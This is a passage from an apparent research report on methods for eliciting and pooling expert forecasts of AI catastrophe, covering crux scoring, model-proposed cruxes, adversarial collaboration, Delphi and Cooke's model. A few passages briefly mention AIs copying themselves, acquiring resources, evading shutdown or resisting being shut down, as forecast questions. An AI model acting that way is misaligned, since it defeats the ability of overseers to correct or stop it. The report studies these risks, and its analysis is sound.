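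Very low probabilities make this worse. The sceptic in the VOD example gets 11% of the maximum VOI from the crux. If the sceptic had said 9% instead of 5.5% for the case where c happens, the score would have been 32%. Few people can distinguish between those two probabilities when thinking about the end of the century.

The two groups also read some questions differently. If no AI is both capable and aligned by 2070, the worried experts would on average think extinction more likely, presumably because they imagine capable but unaligned AIs. The superforecasters would on average think it less likely, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they pictured a world without capable AI. Asking separately whether capable AI exists and whether it is aligned would show whether the groups disagree about more than the wording.

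A project can't save an expert like Erdil time by having somebody else answer for him. Because the experts were busy, five colleagues and collaborators who knew their views well screened the questions for them, but they were poor at guessing which ones the experts would find informative. For questions about 2030, their guesses were negatively correlated with the experts' own scores. One question, about AIs buying goods without human help, was picked at random from the bottom half of the screeners' ranking, and the experts ranked it second.

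The other main obstacle is the effort required of experts, who were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. The worried experts also learned far more from the later questions (5.9% of the maximum on average) than from those due by 2030 (0.6%), so they would have to wait longer for the more useful answers. The wait is less of a problem in the 2029 case because the ultimate question is only two years away.

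### Can language models find the cruxes?

Language models could make this work much cheaper if they proposed good cruxes themselves. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model received up to ten news articles and had to propose one crux that would be settled within a particular 30-day period.

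To score a crux, another model searched the news for whether and when it was settled. The score is the KL divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment and its average price in the 24 hours after. A crux that nobody could settle scored zero. The average score over many cruxes estimates how informative a model's questions are, but a single score isn't that crux's VOI, since only one of the two answers happens.

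| Source of cruxes | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| A random moment in the period | 0.007 |
| The largest price change, picked in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. The figure picked in hindsight isn't a realistic target, because many price changes come from unpredictable news, but it shows that the models have a lot of room to improve. Scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability (0.90), and all eight models are now behind the best available, so newer models would probably do better.

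The cruxes also helped other forecasters somewhat. When Dai and colleagues gave three other models the answers to Opus 4.6's cruxes, the models' average Brier score, a measure of squared error, fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, perhaps because many were about what people announced, while Opus 4.6's were more often about what people did.

Small differences in a crux's wording had large effects on its score. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved when the police arrested two suspects, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had little left to learn, so the second scored 0.002 bits. A crux in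 the 2029 case could score low for the same reason if it depends on a company publishing a result that its staff have already discussed in public.

Market prices can't show what would change a particular person's mind. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict their own cruxes. They collected nine model forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and about thirty for each of 15 Metaculus questions. They compared the written reasoning in pairs of forecasts of the same event and extracted the factual questions on which the two differed. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any of the forecasts.

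For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, while one found in the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reber and colleagues grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both kinds. For the basketball games, 13.4% did, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels "named in advance" and "found in the forecasts" were randomly reassigned. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Both overlaps were lower than random labelling would produce, so the two methods tend to produce different questions. Asking for more specific cruxes closed only about a third of the gap for the basketball games.

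Extracting cruxes from a single forecast worked better but still missed many. The basketball forecasts came from fairly small models, and on the Metaculus questions the model naming cruxes in advance didn't have the web pages that the forecasters found. The scoring also gave trivial and important cruxes equal weight, so the models may have identified the most important ones in advance.

On this evidence, language models can already do part of the job. In CruxBench, 95% of the questions Opus 4.6 wrote could be settled, and writing questions took much of the staff's effort in the conditional trees study. For the 2029 case, staff could have a strong model forecast the question thirty times, extract the points where its forecasts differ, and draft several wordings of each. Erdil and Kokotajlo would then only need to rate a short list. Neither study shows that a model could do the rating for them,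 and the experience with the human stand-ins is a reason to doubt it.

Like the models, people may have trouble naming their cruxes in advance. It is therefore worth comparing the reasons experts wrote for high and low forecasts, as LEAP's staff did, as well as asking each expert directly.

### What can go wrong

VOI scores are only as reliable as the probabilities people give. VOI filters out most dramatic but improbable cruxes, though not all, as the superforecaster with the hundredfold update shows. Staff should look at the chance of each event as well as its score, and prefer events that everyone involved thinks are reasonably likely. McCaslin and colleagues sometimes lowered a question's threshold or removed a condition to make the event more probable, which usually made the question simpler too.

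Incoherent answers, in which one crux contributes more than a person's whole probability of U, are easier to catch. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected 647 sets of forecasts from people with opposed views on AI who were looking for cruxes together. They dropped six that were still incoherent after participants had a chance to revise them, and another seven that implied catastrophe was impossible or certain if the crux didn't happen, which they took to be mistakes. Random numbers would sometimes pass this coherence check, so passing it doesn't show that an answer is sensible.

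Correlated cruxes are harder to deal with. If two cruxes each offer 13.6% of the maximum VOI but will almost certainly have the same answer, learning both is worth little more than learning one. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts on combinations of cruxes, so their results can't show how much of the disagreement several cruxes would explain together. McCaslin and colleagues asked for such forecasts on four of the superforecasters' top yes-or-no questions. For each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers, seven superforecasters estimated its probability and the probability of extinction given that combination.

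If all four alarming events happened, the group's average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before. Multiplying the average increases for the four separate questions would instead give a rise of about 1,400 times, which would take the group's original 0.25% above 300%. This impossible result comes partly from averaging ratios across people, but much of the information in the four questions probably overlaps too. Each added crux doubles the number of combinations, so a project should examine combinations of only the best three or four cruxes.

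The most serious problem is that people may not update as they said they would. Between the main survey and the survey on combinations, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. This raised the average from about 0.25% to 0.94%, although none of the four questions had been settled. Thinking about combinations may have changed some minds, and recent events may also have contributed.

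Asking experts what would change their minds can also show that their forecasts should already be different. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought there was an even chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards. He then realised that his present forecast must be too low and decided to raise it tenfold. Likewise, if Erdil expects most of the coming news to raise his forecast, and expects no unlikely but large downward revision to balance it, he should already be above 20%.

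Even a coherent forecaster may respond to a real event differently than they predicted. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, worried people may picture an AI defying powerful governments, while sceptics picture a harmless glitch that technically meets the definition. Whichever happens, one group will say it isn't what they had in mind. Social pressure and pride may also affect whether people change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

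Nobody yet knows how well people's expected updates on AI predict their actual ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again when the first questions are settled, mostly in 2030. A project on the 2029 case could provide some evidence sooner, because its cruxes should be settled by the end of 2027. Suppose Erdil had said a tenfold speed-up would raise his probability to 80%, but when it happened he moved only to 40%. The staff should ask him what was different about the real event, and consider making his answer the next crux.

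## Bringing opposed experts together

Erdil and Kokotajlo could rate a list of cruxes without speaking to each other. Working on a list together would take much more of their time. People who organise such meetings usually hope that somebody will change their mind, but hardly anybody has in studies of AI risk so far. A project therefore needs other reasons to bring opponents together, and there are some good ones.

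### Kahneman's method

The best-developed format is the adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree on how to test or explain their disagreement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named it, had his first with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls that they disagreed about the role of attention in an effect they were studying. He would design an experiment and get her to agree in advance that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory.

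Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points when a result contradicts their theory. They have little reason to look for an extra assumption that would reconcile the two until they see the result, and finding one is much easier once they know exactly what they have to explain. He concluded that people almost never change their minds about anything that matters, but he still preferred collaboration to the usual exchange of critiques, in which each side caricatures the other and attacks the weakest argument in the caricature.

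In 2001 Kahneman published a protocol with Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist he disagreed with, and Barbara Mellers, who served as their arbiter. Most of the steps below come from their paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). The second step was added later.

1. **Agree on the question.** If the disagreement is deep, also agree on an arbiter whom both sides trust.
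2. **Restate the other side's view** until the other side accepts the summary.
3. **Choose the tests in advance.** Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down. Everyone accepts that the first test will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
4. **Publish jointly.** If the two sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, to a length agreed beforehand. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other pulls out.

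Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a famous error. People who read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought clearer wording would remove the error when people estimate how many of 100 such women fit each description. In the first experiment, the error persisted with one wording that he had expected to remove it and another that both men had expected to remove it. Hertwig then asked for a version without the unrelated filler questions, and the error disappeared with his wordings. Kahneman asked for a version with more filler questions, and the error returned. They still disagreed at the end, but they had found that the filler questions mattered, which neither had set out to test.

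Later collaborators report much the same. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but serious conflict was rare and 27 would do it again. No one said the results had favoured the opponent's theory, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the typical experience is probably worse than these replies suggest.

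### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the first large attempt to get opposed forecasters to persuade each other about AI risk. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's work. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

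Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion between AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The researchers consider this lack of movement puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were mostly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought.

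Readers and participants had simpler explanations. One participant said the discussion had tailed off, and another hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that people could absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so it is also unclear which side should have moved.

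### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

To address these complaints, the institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 that focused on AI, with fewer people and much more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025.

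The project lasted eight weeks. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, so the sceptics had considerably more exposure to the concerned group's case than the concerned group had to theirs.

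| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
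| AI does severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The groups' estimates of its probability didn't overlap even at the end, when the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

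The discussions don't explain all of the movement either. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. No comparison group made the same forecasts without the discussions, so nobody knows how far the medians would have moved anyway.

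### Four possible reasons for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theory without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants considered alignment an unsolved technical problem and thought competition would make companies careless. However, people can list an argument without appreciating its force, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them.

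Another possibility was that the groups expected different things in the near future, in which case events by 2030 should bring their views closer. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the staff turned the best into questions. The table shows each group's median VOI, as a share of the maximum, and the expected change in disagreement (VOD) for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

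| By 2030 | VOI, sceptics | VOI, concerned | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AIs can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% | Falls 5.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% | Falls 2.1% |
| Within one month, the computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold | 0.00% | 0.06% | Falls 1.4% |
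| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | Falls 0.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | Falls 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.00% | 2.43% | Rises 10.3% |

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, but it wouldn't bring them much closer. In the pair with the median result, a sceptic under the alias Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If it didn't, the gap would narrow, almost entirely because Yael would fall to 19.4%. Their combined probability for the finding was about 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 percentage points, against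 22.7 now. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they reduced the present gap by the 5.4% from the VOD calculation.

Blake is unusual in this respect, since the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities. In general, the sceptics said demonstrations would shift their views, though theory hadn't. But they didn't expect the demonstrations, and gave this one a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%.

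The groups' long-term expectations explained more of their disagreement. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but the sceptics expected it to take another three and a half centuries to displace humans as the main force in the world. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, or that many uncommon tasks would still need people. The groups' estimates of the chance of severe harm over 1,000 years differed only modestly, at 30% and 40%.

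That last comparison needs care because the question changed along with the period. Besides extinction, severe harm included AI halving the population or causing average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10. The longer period and the broader definition both bring the groups' forecasts closer together, and we can't tell from the two medians how much each contributes. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead, either. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was far too high, so it would be wrong to describe the sceptics as a group that considers advanced AI safe.

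The remaining explanation was that the groups differ in their broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents, and expected something similar when AIs become much more capable than people. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

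### Why so little changed

Two people can treat new evidence in the same way and still disagree because they started from different assumptions. Suppose both groups heard an argument that quadrupled the odds of catastrophe. Someone at 0.1% would go to 0.4%, and someone at 25% would go to 57%. Moving the sceptic to 20% would take evidence that multiplied the odds by about 250. But different starting assumptions explain only why a gap remained. An argument that quadrupled everyone's odds would have raised both groups' estimates, and neither group's rose. The participants must have heard most of the arguments before or given them almost no weight.

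Trust in long arguments may explain the second of these. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study disagreed about how to interpret it. One pointed out that sceptics can appeal to history, since nobody has ever built AGI and no technology has ever killed everyone. Anyone who expects a break with history, the reader argued, has the burden of proof and needs several steps to explain why. On this view, the concerned group makes long arguments because its position requires them, which is little evidence of the kind of argument it prefers.

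A superforecaster from the original tournament agreed, but didn't think it helped the concerned side. The superforecaster argued that long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that if one doesn't persuade careful people with good records after many hours, it probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. Another reader replied that those records were on geopolitical questions settled within months, and that several concerned participants had records as good or better. Others objected that the organisers had picked the sceptics for being sceptical. The superforecaster answered that the original tournament hadn't picked its superforecasters for scepticism, and they hadn't changed their minds either.

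This answer has some force, though the discussion in the tournament was thinner. The argument about the burden of proof is weaker. AGI has never existed, so the fact that it has never caused a catastrophe is little evidence about its risk. The concerned group also reversed the burden, arguing that survival requires many things to go right, just as the sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Either side can demand proof from the other if its own outcome is treated as the default. A forecast has no default, so it would be more useful for both sides to assign probabilities to the same short chain of premises and see where they disagree.

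Group loyalty is harder to assess. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This fits Kahneman's view that people believe what those they love and trust believe, and mistake their reasons for the cause of their beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' judgement, and so expected that peers who changed their minds by 2030 would probably have learned something important. The study can't separate these two explanations. A later one could, by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds and then showing them the evidence that persuaded those peers. Participants who cared only about the information should give little weight to their peers' opinion once they had seen the evidence.

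The selection of participants made convergence less likely. The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament that paid people to write persuasive reasons, and their forecasts were still below 1% at the end. In effect, the organisers chose people whom such arguments don't persuade. That was reasonable in a study of deep disagreement, but the result can't show how an average expert would respond.

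The biggest difference from Kahneman's collaborations may be that the 2023 participants got no results during their debate. Kahneman and Hertwig argued over three experiments, with data from each. The 2023 participants agreed on tests that would mostly be settled in 2030, so for eight weeks they had little to consider except each other's arguments. The wait would be much shorter in the 2029 case.

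### Debates, double crux and conferences

Lighter formats take much less time. A public debate lasts a few hours and leaves a recording that staff can search for arguments, as with the conversation Patel hosted between Erdil and Kokotajlo. However, the speakers are mainly addressing the audience, and a debate usually changes the audience's views rather than the speakers'.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of about 180 people, 89 answered the same survey before and after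 the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

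The pattern fits the 2023 study, in that people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. But it is weak evidence about experts, because that 20% is only two people. The speaker also co-wrote the study, there was no control group, and an audience that starts at 50% is far from typical. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, after an hour with one main speaker. Someone would have to repeat the event with an equally able sceptic to find out whether the newcomers had learned something or merely agreed with the speaker.

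A double crux conversation is smaller and more private. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, developed the technique for two people who disagree about a claim. Each lists the cruxes for their own view, and they compare lists to find one they share but disagree about. They then discuss that crux, and repeat the process if they get stuck. An example of a double crux is the test Kokotajlo and Erdil devised in 2023 on when AI assistants could do the work of machine-learning engineers.

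The technique needs no moderator and can take an hour, so it is worth trying first. It may often fail on AI risk, because the sceptics' top cruxes in 2023 had nothing in common with those of the concerned group, apart from each group's interest in its own peers. When two people find no shared crux, they should each write down one of their own, because a project can investigate both.

Conferences can involve more people. The Curve, held in Berkeley since 2024, brings together sceptics and people from AI companies, safety research and policy. An event like this is a good place to find a capable opponent for an expert already on the list, and to see whether two people get along before asking them to collaborate. But a project can use their informal conversations only if someone writes them up and both people approve the text.

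### Using AI to prepare the collaboration

Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration is clerical, and language models can do some of it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute among psychologists over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show where they conflicted, and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses.

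This is a better outcome than either AI-risk study achieved, but the models may not be the reason. There was no comparison with a collaboration that didn't use AI, and it may have helped that the psychologists were able to run a decisive experiment. For the 2029 case, a model could draft the summaries and candidate tests before the first meeting, and both men might trust a draft that neither camp had written. If the question is how fast AI is improving, they might also want to know which company made the model, because that company could have an interest in the answer.

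Whoever drafts the tests, opposed experts may agree on ones that miss their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that insisting on a prediction from every theory can push researchers towards testing peripheral matters. Erdil and Kokotajlo could easily agree on a question about benchmark scores, but the answer would give little evidence about whether a software loop will keep going. A test on which only one of them has a firm prediction may be more informative.

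### When a meeting is worth its cost

Judging by the median hours, the 22 participants in the 2023 study spent about 1,200 hours on it in total, not counting staff time. A project shouldn't spend that much time in the hope of changing experts' minds. A few hours are justified if the staff still can't describe one side's view in words that side accepts, since an opponent will often notice a gap that a neutral interviewer missed.

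A meeting can also show that people who disagree about the odds agree about what to do. One sceptic in 2023 thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response. A minister would want to know that and could not have learned it from the median forecasts. If a test will produce results before a decision has to be made, it is also useful to have both sides sign a statement beforehand of how they would interpret those results. They will be tempted to back out of it, but readers can compare what they say later with what they signed.

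Three sessions of about two hours each would probably be enough for Erdil and Kokotajlo. In the first, each would restate the other's view until the other accepted the restatement. In the second, they would agree on two or three tests due by the end of 2027, and each would write down his forecast for every possible result and what he would say if the result went against him. They would hold the third session when the results came in, and review them alongside what each had written. If they can't agree on any test that will produce results by then, the staff should stop after the first session and spend the money on gathering evidence.

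## Combining expert judgements with Delphi, weighted panels and averages

A government that consults thirty experts about the 2029 question will usually want one figure or one range, and established procedures can produce one. Delphi and the IDEA protocol let experts see one another's answers and revise their own. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. In every case, someone still has to choose a formula for pooling the answers, and when the forecasts differ widely, that choice can change the result severalfold.

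### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the early 1950s. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five questionnaires the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360. Nobody ever found out the right answer, so the experiment showed only that the method can bring experts' estimates closer together.

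A typical Delphi study goes like this:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons.
2. The staff work out the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and collect the reasons without names.
3. The experts read this summary and answer again. The staff ask anyone outside the middle half to explain why.
4. The staff repeat the process until the answers stop moving, usually after two to four rounds, and report the final median and spread.

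Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to contradict famous ones, and for anyone famous to back down without embarrassment. It would help Erdil and Kokotajlo less, because most panellists would recognise their arguments.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than the pooled answers of people who never interacted in 12 of 16 studies, and more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 of 8. But many of the experiments used students and almanac questions, so they are weak evidence about forecasts decades ahead. Feedback can also pull people towards the group when the group is wrong. In a 1975 experiment by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, participants who saw a false group average moved towards it.

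*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used Delphi with 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, saw their peers' ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. The forecasts ran to late 2030. According to MIT Sloan, this five-year horizon was short enough for grounded assessments and long enough to include emerging risks.

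On average, the experts thought that each of 18 risks, out of 24, had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AIs with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. The threshold for a "catastrophe" was low, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They also warn against reading the 18 figures as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts were not asked for the joint probability.

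For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, consensus meant that 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of a risk and a group whose median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". This difference is partly due to the scale, because a median of 5 requires about half the experts to have chosen 5, while a median of 3 can come from ratings spread evenly between 1 and 5.

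The experts agreed much less about priorities. When each chose their top three concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if they had chosen at random.

The written reasons helped the researchers find a problem with one question that they couldn't have diagnosed from the ratings alone. They had asked about risks to the welfare of AIs, but their severity scale covered only harm to people and institutions. The comments showed that experts were interpreting the question in different ways, so the researchers left those ratings out of the main charts.

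Delphi puts more pressure on experts with minority views. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% and sees a median of 10% has to defend that estimate in every round or change it, and changing it is less work. A reader who sees only the final median can't tell whether dissenters who changed their estimates were persuaded or just tired of defending them. Staff can largely fix this by publishing the first-round answers alongside the final ones, with the reasons of everyone who stayed far from the median.

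### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Researchers at the University of Melbourne adapted it from Delphi and used it in an American geopolitical forecasting tournament in the 2010s. The main change is that the experts talk to each other:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert researches the question and makes a private estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see all the estimates, usually under code names. A facilitator asks them to explain the differences, share evidence and settle what the words mean.
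3. **Estimate.** Each makes a second private estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The staff combine the second estimates, usually by giving everyone equal weight.

For a quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth is in that range. The staff then widen or narrow the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI would make a company's research 3 times faster by the end of 2027, and he was 60% sure that the answer would be between 2 and 8. To get a 90% range, the staff would multiply the distance from his best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a lower end of 3 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 and an upper end of 3 + 5 × 1.5 = 10.5. This is a rule of thumb, so he should see the new range and correct it if he disagrees.

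Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 by asking 76 participants in eight groups to forecast 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled judgements almost always outperformed individual ones, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. The outcomes were known soon enough to score the forecasts, which again makes this a much easier setting than AI catastrophe.

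IDEA doesn't require consensus, so an expert who loses the argument in the discussion can still submit the same number, and it gets the same weight in the average as anyone else's. But experts give their reasons in conversation, so those reasons are lost unless someone writes them down. For a project that has already planned a meeting, IDEA adds little more than a facilitator and two private estimates from each expert.

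### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed his model at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s and early 1990s for problems such as nuclear safety. Others have since used it on volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the questions under study along with a set of test questions, often ten or more, whose answers the project staff know or will soon learn. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

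The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* test questions, shares *s* of true answers in the four intervals and expected shares *p*,

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)).

The sum is the same KL divergence that VOI uses, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that for one expert, the answers to 20 test questions fell 6, 6, 4 and 4 into the intervals, where 1, 9, 9 and 1 were expected. Half the answers were outside this expert's 90% ranges, when only two should have been. The calculation is

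0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.531.

Multiplying by 40 gives 21.2. A well-calibrated expert would get a figure that high about once in 10,000 tries, so the calibration score is about 0.0001. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 would score about 0.83.

Anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The score for each question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is the probability assigned to each interval and *r* is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one with 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04. The staff average the scores over the questions.

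An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration affects the weight much more than information does because it varies much more between experts. If the badly calibrated expert above had three times the information score of the well-calibrated one, the well-calibrated expert would still get almost 3,000 times the weight.

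In 2017, Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They set the performance weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 studies. This is good evidence, although they used their own index, which rewards calibration and information together, and the held-back questions resembled those used to set the weights.

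This resemblance is the difficulty with AI, although test questions about the near future do exist. In April 2026, for instance, LEAP asked how long a software task AIs would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone whose 95th percentile was just above the median was likely to be wrong by December. Staff could also ask companies and evaluation groups for unpublished results to use in test questions, since AI experts will already have seen the published ones.

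But a good score on such test questions shows that someone follows current trends and knows the limits of their own knowledge. It may not show how well they judge whether a software feedback loop will stall. For the 2029 case, test questions about research speed in 2027 would be close enough to be useful. For extinction by 2100, nobody can write a test question that resembles the real one, so anyone using the weights would have to hope that skill carries over from other questions. The weights might also be similar for both camps, since the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament have been about equally accurate so far.

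The model doesn't take experts' reasons as input. The weight it gives a minority view depends on how the people who hold that view score on the test. One dissenter with a high score can outweigh the rest of the panel, and a larger group with low scores can have no influence on the result. A project that uses the model should therefore publish the unweighted answers too.

### Which average?

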